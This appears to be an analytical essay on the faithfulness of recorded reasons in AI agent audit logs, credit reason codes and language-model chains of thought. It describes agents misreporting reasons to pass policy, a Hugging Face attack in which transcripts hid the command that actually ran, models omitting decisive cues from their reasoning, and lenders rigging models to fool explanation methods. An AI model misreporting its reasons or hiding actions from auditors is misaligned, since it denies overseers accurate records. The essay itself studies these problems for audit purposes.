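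The question about reproducing a decision is also a limited test. Chernov could recover the choice in all ten decisions by taking the highest-ranked candidate marked in the artifact as having passed policy. If a faulty check had marked the wrong candidate, this procedure would have reproduced the mistake. Rerunning the policy on the saved inputs, as envisaged in the payment protocol, is a stronger test. The prototype's artifacts would not support a full rerun, because they omit the context in which the software decided and give policy versions only in the text of rejection messages.

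### A declaration from the agent

None of this explains why an agent proposed an action. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, tries to address this by making the agent declare its reason with every request. This is another individual draft, with version 04 dated 10 June 2026 and version 05 issued on 30 June.

In version 04, the agent sends its declaration to an enforcement component in the same call that requests the action. The declaration includes the goal, a "reasoning basis", a confidence level from 0 to 1, and whether the agent thinks a person should decide instead. The reasoning basis combines a free-text rationale with a model-written code, which is a type from a fixed list.

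The agent can declare one of six types of reason: that it is applying a rule, drawing an inference, following an instruction, gathering information to reduce uncertainty, moving a larger mission to its next stage, or retrying after a refusal or failure. In Sato's examples, confirming a booking because payment has arrived counts as applying a rule, and choosing a room to suit a guest's preferences counts as inference. An agent that retries must describe what failed, what has changed and why the new attempt should work.

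An auditor could count these types as easily as check-issued codes, but the model chose them. The agent also reports its own confidence level, which the enforcement component does not verify. Sato allows simple agents to send a shorter form without a reason or a confidence level, and the enforcement component then records the reason as "UNSPECIFIED" and the confidence as 0.5. The log marks these entries, and an analyst who averages the confidence levels without excluding them will include numbers that no agent reported.

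Sato also lets the policy depend on what the agent declares. One sample policy permits a payment only if the agent declares that it is following an instruction, and another lets an agent close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. The payment protocol has the opposite rule, that an agent should gain nothing from its wording. Under Sato's policy, an agent whose payment was refused when it declared an inference could try again and declare an instruction. The description must identify where the instruction came from, so an investigator could check it later, but the draft's validation steps do not include looking up the instruction. For audit purposes, it seems clearly better to keep the model's reason out of the decision, because an agent that can get permission by giving a particular reason has a motive to misreport.

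After the action, the enforcement component compares the name of the action the agent declared with the name of the action that ran. If they differ by even one character, it records a critical finding and suspends the session until a person has reviewed it. This test would catch an agent that declared one type of action and performed another. But because it compares only names, an agent could declare a payment for a false reason, make the payment and receive a match. Sato acknowledges that an agent may misrepresent its reasoning, and that the declaration does not prove intent.

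### Before execution is not before the choice

Sato still claims that declaring intent before execution makes "ex-post fabrication of intent structurally impossible". Whether this is right depends on which event "ex-post" refers to.

An agent chooses an action, writes a declaration and then executes the action. Sato's rule fixes the order of the last two steps. If the enforcement component works properly, nobody can see a payment go wrong and then write a better reason for it. This protection matters because hindsight is a common motive for rewriting a record.

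But in the draft, the agent reasons and plans before it submits its declaration, so the model can choose an action for one reason and write down another before anything executes. An official who refuses an application out of personal dislike can likewise file a respectable but false reason, correctly dated, before posting the letter. The claim therefore holds for reasons fabricated after the outcome, but not for those fabricated between the choice and the outcome.

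For a language model, the order of choice and reason depends partly on the order in which it fills in the fields. A model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on the text before it. Let $x$ be the input, $a$ the action and $r$ the reason. If the model writes the action first, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a)$$

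The reason does not appear in the term for the action, so that text could not have influenced the choice. Swapping in a different reason afterwards would leave the action as it was. If the model writes the reason first, the probability is

$$P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

and the reason can influence the action. It need not do so. If the model would choose the same action whatever reason it had written, the reason is idle even though it came first. An intervention test on the written reason would tell the two cases apart. Putting the reason first is therefore necessary for the written reason to be a cause, but it is not sufficient.

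A reason that an agent writes after making a choice could still explain the choice correctly, just as a person can accurately explain a past decision. But the reason would not have helped cause the choice, so someone would need other evidence that it is accurate.

Both drafts put the action before the reason in their sample messages. Field order has no meaning in their data format, and neither draft prescribes an order of generation, but a model that fills in the form from top to bottom will generate the action first. A developer could reverse the order with a small change to the prompt, but this might achieve little if the model writes a chain of thought before filling in the form, because the chain of thought may already determine both the action and the official reason. The declaration has one timestamp for all its fields, so an auditor needs the model's raw output to find out whether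 the action or the reason came first.

### Reasons that the software replaces

The software around a model can also separate a reason from its action. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) documented this in an experiment on whether a few planted agents can sway a group. The agents all ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and had to decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a one-sentence reason.

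The experimenters wanted a probability for every decision, so their program read the model's probabilities for the two options at the point where the answer begins and adjusted them. It then used the adjusted probabilities to draw the action at random, so the action could differ from the answer the model wrote. Suppose the adjusted probability of dismissal is 60%, and the accompanying sentence gives a reason for dismissal because that is the likelier option. The program will still draw escalation 40% of the time, and the sentence will then support the action that the program did not take.

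When this happened, the program discarded the sentence. If other agents were due to see a rationale, the program could have the model write a new one to fit the drawn action. Magistrali and Shani examined 92,874 decisions by agents they had not planted, in the condition where agents could see each other's rationales. In 27.2% of these decisions, the drawn action differed from the one the original sentence supported. The program regenerated the rationale in 11.0% of all the decisions and left it empty in 16.2%.

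An auditor reading such a log would notice the blanks. The regenerated rationales would be harder to spot, because each one agrees with its action and would pass any test that only compares the two. They make up about 13% of the non-blank rationales. The program wrote each one after setting the action, so the rationale cannot have caused the action.

The other 73% of decisions kept their original rationale, but it did not influence the action either, because the program took its probabilities from the start of the answer, before the rationale appeared. Magistrali and Shani caution that a generated rationale is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

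The figures come from one model and one unusual way of sampling actions, so they do not give an error rate for agents in general. When agents could not see rationales, the mismatch was only 3.3%. Ordinary software can also create a mismatch if it repairs a faulty tool call, or asks again when a reason is missing, and changes only the action or only the reason. Unless the log keeps the original output and marks the replacement, the final entry will look like a single, coherent decision.

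### Montreal and Ashburn

Some of what an agent reports can be compared with records from other software. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a format, the Agent Execution Record, that combines the agent's reports with these records. Vispute and Kadam work at Oracle's cloud business, and their main example is an agent that investigates why a database has stopped accepting connections.

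For each step, the model writes three fields in addition to the tool calls. "Intent" gives the reason for the step, "observation" gives the agent's conclusion from the result, and "inference" gives how that conclusion affects its plan. In the database case, the agent first looks up the server's network address. It records that it is trying to rule out a network cause (intent), that the addresses resolve correctly (observation), and that it should next check the programs that accept connections (inference). On one of the machines, no such program is running. The agent records that this explains the failed connections but not why the program stopped, and it changes its plan to investigate that machine.

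Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct these reasons from a list of actions. Two agents might make identical tool calls to run the same check on the same machine, one because it is working through every layer of the system in order and the other because it recognised a code in the error message. This is a good argument for recording intent when the agent acts, but it also limits later verification, because even a perfect log of tool calls cannot show which intent was the real one.

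The design adds three recorders outside the agent's control to check the parts of the agent's record that a log can confirm. The first wraps the tool servers and copies every request and response, the second logs each command just before it runs, and the third records changes to files. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a separate program compares the logs with the agent's record. It checks for omitted or invented tool calls, wrong tool names and wrong inputs, then calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

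Vispute and Kadam describe a case from their deployment in which an agent reported searching in the Montreal region, but the request it sent specified Ashburn. Comparing the report with the recorded request exposes the mismatch without any knowledge of the model's internals. Recorders that log what an agent actually does would also help with agents like those in the Hugging Face attack that made their transcripts show one command while another ran.

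The mismatch shows that the agent described its action incorrectly, but not that its stated intent was unfaithful. The agent may have meant to search Montreal and entered the wrong region, in which case the intent did lead to the search. Or it may have copied Ashburn from an earlier request and afterwards described the search as one of Montreal. The log would look the same in both cases. An entry with the correct region and a false reason would receive a perfect score for that call.

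Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may rationalise after the fact or fill the fields with plausible but empty text, and that models from different families produce explanations in different styles. They argue that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is only partly fair, because questioning a model about its notes is less useful than questioning a doctor.

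The March 2026 paper also proposes using the records to test the agent's reported confidence. If experts disagree with the agent's diagnosis more often when its confidence is below 0.7, the number is useful for deciding which cases a person should review, even if it played no part in reaching the diagnosis. The paper only plans these evaluations, including expert ratings of 50 sampled intents, and reports no mismatch rates.

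### What a signature proves

Anyone who can edit a log can change a reason after an incident. Designers guard against this with hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

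Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters the third entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Removing an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

A person who controls the whole log can still rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, or cut off the most recent entries. An outside party can detect this if it holds a copy of a later fingerprint. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The signature does not establish who holds the secret key.

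Sato's draft requires the enforcement component to sign each declaration before evaluating the request, and defines three levels of protection for the signing key. At the lowest level, the component may be a library inside the agent's software, and the application may manage the key. At the middle level, the component runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot access the key. At the highest level, the component runs in protected hardware. The upper two levels also require the operator to register session records with an outside service, which makes it harder for the operator to suppress them.

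These measures protect the text of a reason but don't ensure that it is true. The enforcement component signs each declaration, so the signature proves that the component received those words and that nobody has altered them since. The log would equally preserve a false reason from the agent, a rationale that the software regenerated before signing, or a wrong code from a faulty check. Chains and signatures also can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

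*Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), another individual draft, includes "binding execution results to agent reasoning" among its protocol's functions. Such a link, if secure, can prevent anyone from later attaching the reasoning to a different result, but it cannot show that the reasoning produced the result.

Saha states that the log establishes only what the decision point could verify at the time. When a decision depends on outside evidence, such as an approval document, the entry must therefore show whether the decision point verified the evidence, found that it contradicted the request, or could not reach it. Recording the last two as the same failure would lead a reviewer to look for a forged approval when the server that held it was only offline.

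Protection against tampering also affects how people correct mistakes. The payment protocol forbids editing or deleting entries, so an investigator who finds a wrong reason code has to append a correction. The original code stays in the log with its evidence of integrity intact, and an auditor who counts codes without checking for corrections will include the wrong one.

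## Reason codes calculated from a scoring model

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to state their principal reasons for refusing credit, so they have needed ways to turn a score into a short list of reasons. Credit scoring is not safety-critical in the ordinary sense, because nobody is physically hurt by a refusal, but the same methods work for any scoring model, including one that estimates a hospital patient's risk.

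The simplest models add up weighted inputs. In an invented example, a hospital's software scores the risk that a patient will deteriorate. It adds 0.03 points for each year of age, 0.05 for each heartbeat per minute and 0.6 for each unit of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A 70-year-old woman has a heart rate of 120 and a lactate level of 4, and her score sets off an alarm. To explain the alarm, the software has to compare her with a reference patient, in this case a 60-year-old with a heart rate of 80 and a lactate level of 1. Relative to that patient, her age adds 0.3 points, her heart rate 2.0 and her lactate 1.8. The software can therefore log heart rate and lactate as calculated codes, in that order.

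Once the hospital has chosen the comparison patient, these figures leave little to dispute. Dividing a score among its inputs is harder when the effect of one input depends on another, as it often does in machine learning models.

### The duty to give reasons

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to explain credit refusals. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives specific reasons or discloses the right to ask for them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders in practice list no more than four reasons. The reasons on the regulation's sample form include "length of employment" and "bankruptcy".

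Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their position or correct an error. Shanklin and colleagues point out that discouraging discrimination depends on faithful reasons. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and report an innocuous reason.

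The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender to give accurate reasons and to include every factor that was a principal reason. It does not prescribe a method for finding these factors, but it gives two examples. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Barocas and his co-authors say it is unclear whether lenders use either method. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

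In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular clarifying that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the duty in 2025, along with other guidance. The circulars had only explained an existing duty, and the statute and the official interpretation remain in force.

The CFPB changed the regulation itself in April 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the new rule removes all references to "disparate impact", the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. The law firm gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement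 Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use statistical analyses of this kind to identify discriminatory lending under the Act.

The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. It probably makes the accuracy of individual notices more important, because if the regulator no longer looks for discrimination in lending patterns, the stated reasons are one of the few remaining places where discrimination might show up.

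### From a score to a notice

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for calculating the reasons, developed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later filed a patent application for it. The procedure starts with a model that estimates the probability $p$ that an applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a cut-off. The calculation uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because lenders typically fit their models on this scale. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

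The lender first groups related inputs into factors. In an example using simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers, the researchers group their model's ten inputs into five factors: balances, length of credit history, utilization (how heavily the person uses existing credit), late payments, and inquiries (requests by lenders to see the person's credit file).

Next, the lender chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve. In the illustration, this applicant has the 75th-percentile value of each input and a default probability of 1.6%, below the cut-off of 25%.

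The software then works out how much of the difference between the two applicants comes from each factor. It starts with the reference's record and replaces one factor at a time with the refused applicant's values, noting how far the log-odds move at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which factors have already changed, the software averages over every possible order. Let $f(S)$ be the log-odds when the factors in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's. With $m$ factors in total, the contribution of factor $k$ is

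$$E_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{k\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $k$. The method is called baseline Shapley, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The contributions add up to the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. With five factors, the software must score 32 records, and each extra factor doubles that number.

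Finally, the lender reports the factors with the largest contributions. One refused applicant in the illustration had a default probability of 29.4%, which put the log-odds 3.24 above the reference. Length of credit history contributed 1.93 of this, inquiries contributed 1.17, and the other three factors together contributed 0.14. A two-reason notice would therefore list length of credit history and inquiries.

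Grouping related inputs can change which reasons appear in a notice. Another applicant had a default probability of 85.8%. When Nair and colleagues treated all ten inputs separately, the three largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85), the amount past due (1.71) and the length of credit history (1.57). A two-reason notice would have given late payments twice and omitted credit history. After grouping, late payments contributed 4.48 and credit history 1.79, so both would appear.

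Grouping can make a code vague. One of the Wells Fargo researchers returned to this problem in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026). If credit limit, balance and utilization form one group, a large contribution from the group does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. Someone still has to choose the wording of the notice, because the Shapley calculation does not determine it.

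### Half of a joint effect

Averaging over orders can also leave the most useful correction out of the notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The applicant has all four factors and is 9.5 above the reference.

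In half of all orders, credit history changes before utilization and adds nothing, because utilization still has the reference's value. In the other half, it changes after utilization and adds the full 4. Its average contribution is therefore 2, and utilization's is also 2 by the same reasoning.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
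| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason notice lists late payments and inquiries, but correcting either credit history or utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilization wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

Suppose the reference's log-odds are −7 and the lender refuses anyone above −1, a default probability of about 27%. The applicant's log-odds are 2.5. Correcting the utilization figure alone would lower them to −1.5, and the lender would approve the loan, but correcting the late payments alone would lower them only to −0.5, and the lender would still refuse.

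Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice. The figures in the right-hand column do count them twice, so they add up to 13.5, although the whole difference is only 9.5. Dividing the effect helps an analyst who wants to account for the score, but it matters less to the applicant, because the notice lists reasons without their sizes.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work either. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has at least one of two problems, and this applicant has both. As with the prescription that failed two checks, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero. The Shapley method again gives each problem 2, which is more sensible than zero. But it gave the same contributions for the joint effect, where the applicant could remove the 4 points by fixing either problem, whereas this applicant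 would have to fix both.

"Correcting a factor" also means something different for an error than for a true entry. A credit bureau can fix a wrong utilization figure in a day, but a person with a short credit history can only wait. Even a correct calculation of what the score depends on may be poor advice about what to do. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could qualify by earning more or by staying longer in a job. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her length of employment falls back to zero, so she may still not qualify.

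### Compared with whom?

Every contribution also depends on the reference. In the hospital example, heart rate contributed 2.0 points to the alarm and lactate 1.8. If the comparison patient's lactate were 0.5 instead of 1, lactate would contribute 2.1 points and become the leading reason, even though the woman and the model would be the same.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this happens in simulated credit data. They examined 400 refused applicants in each of five simulated populations and compared each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 from that narrow band either at random or by picking the people whom the model treated most like the applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it for only about 7%.

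One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had recently been at least 90 days late on one account and was using 53% of the available credit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments. Compared with this group, late payments contributed 1.87 and the revolving credit variables, which include the share of credit used, contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had been late on a payment, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, late payments contributed 0.61 and the revolving credit variables 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the difference between the two sets of contributions was unusually large.

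The random comparison also produced an odd second reason. Length of credit history contributed 0.40 towards the refusal, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. This happened because the researchers designed their simulation so that people with high utilization were less likely to default if their accounts were newer. The code would accurately reflect the model. But the notice does not have to include whether a factor's value was too high or too low, so the applicant would read "length of credit history" and probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

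A lender can prevent this result by restricting the model. Nair and his co-authors argue that credit models should never treat a longer history as a disadvantage, and they build this restriction into their own model. A history longer than the reference's then cannot contribute to the refusal. The restriction makes the notice easier to understand by changing the model's decisions.

Several references are defensible. The Wells Fargo paper mentions applicants with very favourable values, applicants with median values, and the approvable record closest to the refused one. The closest approvable record would show an applicant the smallest change needed, but it differs from person to person, and its position depends on an estimated boundary between approval and refusal.

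Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to that boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, partly to show the applicant what fell short of qualifying. Regulation B's first example supports this choice, since it uses people at or slightly above the passing score. By this standard, the reference in the bank's illustration was a poor choice, because its default probability of 1.6% was far below the 25% cut-off. However, Barocas and his co-authors caution that an explanation built around near-misses may be good advice but leave the applicant unaware that another factor counted heavily against her.

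To find out whether a factor adds information about risk, the lender needs a different comparison. Suppose 10% of people who match an applicant on late payments, inquiries and other details default, and adding the applicant's utilization raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default have risen by a factor of 2.25, and Sudjianto and Burakov measure the new information as the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. If two fields record the same late payment, each has a value of zero on this measure, because the lender can already infer it from the other. A model may still give points to both fields. The Shapley contributions would then divide the score correctly without showing that either field adds information about risk.

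### Three measures of faithfulness

An auditor could run an intervention test on a list of reasons, but the result depends on which factors the auditor changes. Researchers have turned several versions of the test into numerical measures. Let $s(x)$ be the score that supports the decision, here the applicant's log-odds of default, and let $R$ be the set of factors in the notice.

*Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the listed factors change to the reference's values and everything else stays the same. Writing $x^{\setminus R}$ for the changed record, it is

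$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A large fall is good, because it means that the score depended on the listed factors.

*Sufficiency* uses the opposite change. The listed factors keep the applicant's values and all the others change to the reference's, which gives the record $x^R$:

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

Here a small fall is good, because it means that the listed factors were enough to support the score.

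*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each factor a number. If $\phi$ is the list of these numbers and $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the record, it is the average squared error when the numbers are used to predict the change in the score:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\right]$$

A low value is good. The result depends on which changes the auditor allows. In the credit example, a simple choice is to pick one of the four factors at random, each equally likely, and change it to the reference's value.

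The example's numbers are enough to calculate all three measures. The table compares the Shapley explanation with two alternatives. One uses the effect of changing each factor alone, and the other is a plain notice that lists late payments and credit history without numbers.

| Explanation | Factors listed | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
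|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley contributions | Late payments, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Single-change effects | Credit history, utilization | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Plain notice | Late payments, credit history | – | 6.5 | 7 |

The single-change explanation does better than the Shapley explanation on infidelity but worse on the other two measures. The plain notice does better than the Shapley notice on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Changing late payments and credit history removes 7 points, because the joint effect of short credit history and high utilization disappears when credit history changes. But if late payments and credit history are the only adverse factors left, they account for just 3 points, because a short credit history has no effect without high utilization.

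Shanklin and colleagues prove the same point using a small artificial model with four on-off inputs and a maximum score of 20. One explanation correctly predicts the effect of switching off each input alone, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two inputs do worse on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness than the top two from either of the other explanations compared. When only the first explanation's top two inputs are on, the score is 1. The model is not especially strange, since switching an input on never lowers the score.

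Some researchers have taken such disagreements as a reason to distrust the measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and his co-authors interpret the disagreements differently. They argue that a faithful explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a list of factors doesn't specify whether that claim is about dependence, sufficiency or the largest shares of the score. Whoever chooses a measure also chooses one of these claims, and has to justify that choice by how the explanation will be used.

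This seems right, and more useful than looking for one correct measure. A lender who wants applicants to find errors has reason to test the effect of changing single factors, while an investigator who wants to know whether the listed factors alone could have led to the refusal has reason to test sufficiency.

But even if everyone accepts that the use must justify the measure, two competent auditors could still disagree about the same notice. When the researchers applied this principle to credit notices, they could justify a reference near the passing score, but not a rule for joint effects. The law gives notices more than one purpose, and these can favour different lists of reasons. They also left for future work what counts as a good result in each comparison and how to combine the results. FinRegLab, a research organisation, used different criteria again when it tested tools for producing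 these notices.

### When the lender wants to hide the reason

A dishonest lender can exploit the same freedom of choice. Shanklin and his co-authors, citing Bordt and colleagues (2022), say that ambiguity in explanations calculated after a decision can let providers select ones that are hard to contest. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) likewise assert in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that an institution can choose whichever explanation method makes it look least biased.

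For the applicant who was 90 days late, a lender could easily calculate the contributions against both groups of passing applicants and report the list it preferred. Every number would be correct, and an auditor who repeated the calculation with the lender's chosen group would get the same answer. Fixing the reference policy before any decisions and storing its version in the decision record would stop the lender from choosing case by case, although the lender could still have picked a policy that suited it at the start.

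A lender can also rig the model itself. The Shapley method scores mixtures of two people's records, and most of these mixtures do not match any real person's record. If the model can distinguish them from real applications, it can score them differently.

Suppose a model refuses people because of their postcode, which the lender uses as a stand-in for race, and ignores late payments. An applicant with both a targeted postcode and late payments scores 5 points higher than a reference applicant with neither. To divide the 5 points between the two features, the software must also score a record with only the targeted postcode and a record with only the late payments.

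| Record | Honest model | Rigged model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with targeted postcode only | 5 | 0 |
| Mixture with late payments only | 0 | 5 |
| Real applicant | 5 | 5 |
| **Contribution of postcode** | **5** | **0** |
| **Contribution of late payments** | **0** | **5** |

Both models refuse the same real applicant with the same score, and in both cases the contributions add up to 5. But the rigged model's notice gives late payments as the reason. Checking the sum does not reveal the tampering, because the sum depends only on the scores for the two real records, and the lender tampered with the scores for mixtures of them.

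The rigged model works only if it can detect a mixture, and careless calculation can make mixtures detectable. Utilization is the balance divided by the credit limit. If the software combines one person's balance with another's limit and utilization, the three figures no longer agree, which never happens in a correct record. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used the same general trick to hide a classifier's racial bias from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that also work by scoring altered inputs.

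Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three figures together, which removes that clue. They do not check whether one person's credit use is plausible alongside another's payment history, so other clues may remain. An auditor could instead look for real applicants who have similar records but different postcodes. This would avoid mixtures, but other differences between the applicants could mislead the auditor.

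Mixed records can also be a problem for models that weren't designed to deceive, because a model may be unreliable on combinations that were rare in its training data. In the simulation, the typical error on mixed records was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as for real refused applicants. This error is small compared with the average difference of 1.48 between refused applicants and their references, but large enough to reorder two factors with similar contributions.

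Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that before using a model, an institution such as a lender publish a diagram of the causal routes by which a characteristic like sex could affect a decision, and mark each route as allowed or forbidden. Every decision would get a signed record linking its calculated reasons to that version of the diagram, though the signature would not make the diagram correct.

They tested this on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, using a version of the data in which sex directly affected the outcome. With the correct diagram, their method found that 43% of decisions would change if sex were different and could act only through forbidden routes. When they left the direct route out of the diagram, the figure dropped to 1.2%, and the method missed the discrimination.

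## Whether language models report what drove their answers

A scoring model has a fixed set of inputs, which an auditor can change one at a time. A language model reads text, and any sentence in that text might affect its answer, including one that nobody thought of as an input. Unlike a scoring model, it can also write an account of how it reached the answer. To test whether these accounts are faithful, researchers plant a cue in the text and check whether the account mentions it. They also edit the account to see whether the answer changes, and a few have compared accounts with the computation inside the model.

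### A professor's suggestion

Planting a cue is an intervention test on the input. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question with B. The experimenter asks the question again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, and the model now answers D. Nothing else changed, so the added sentence probably caused the switch. If the chain of thought works through the chemistry to D and never mentions the professor, the experimenter counts it as unfaithful.

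*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this method. In some of its prompts, the positions of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure seemed to favour one answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

Researchers at Anthropic then tried the method on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. For their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so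 a long, detailed rationale did not indicate a complete one. After further training led a model to exploit cues for reward, it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

### Rates by model and by cue

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues. All six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, which Young picked at random. Young counted a cue as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested. Young left one cue out of the comparison because it only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and added no text for the model to mention. The other five produced 10,276 influenced answers.

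Young judged the chains of thought in two ways. In the main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each one and decided whether it relied on the cue to reach the answer. The alternative method first searched for phrases that indicate the cue, such as "the professor said". Any match counted as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models judged the chains of thought that had no match.

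| Model | Cue acknowledged, Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Cue acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
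| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

Size explains very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, and their rates are almost 25 points apart.

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate by the phrase search but only the seventh highest by Sonnet's judgment. The two methods disagree even more when the same answers are grouped by cue.

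| What the cue told the model | Influenced answers | Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
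| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Young concludes from Sonnet's ratings that models are least open about social pressure and most open about cues that involve breaking rules. But the professor's opinion ranks second from last in Sonnet's ratings and first in the phrase search, probably because many chains of thought mention the professor without giving the professor as the reason. A model might note the professor's view, work through the chemistry and remark that the two agree. The phrase search would count that text as acknowledging the cue, but Sonnet might not. An auditor reading a logged rationale would have the same difficulty, since a true cause can appear there as a passing remark.

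DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company hosting the model may have updated it between the two experiments. These rates are therefore not fixed properties of a model, and the 74.8% figure does not measure the share of DeepSeek-R1's rationales that an auditor can trust.

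Models may also report some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

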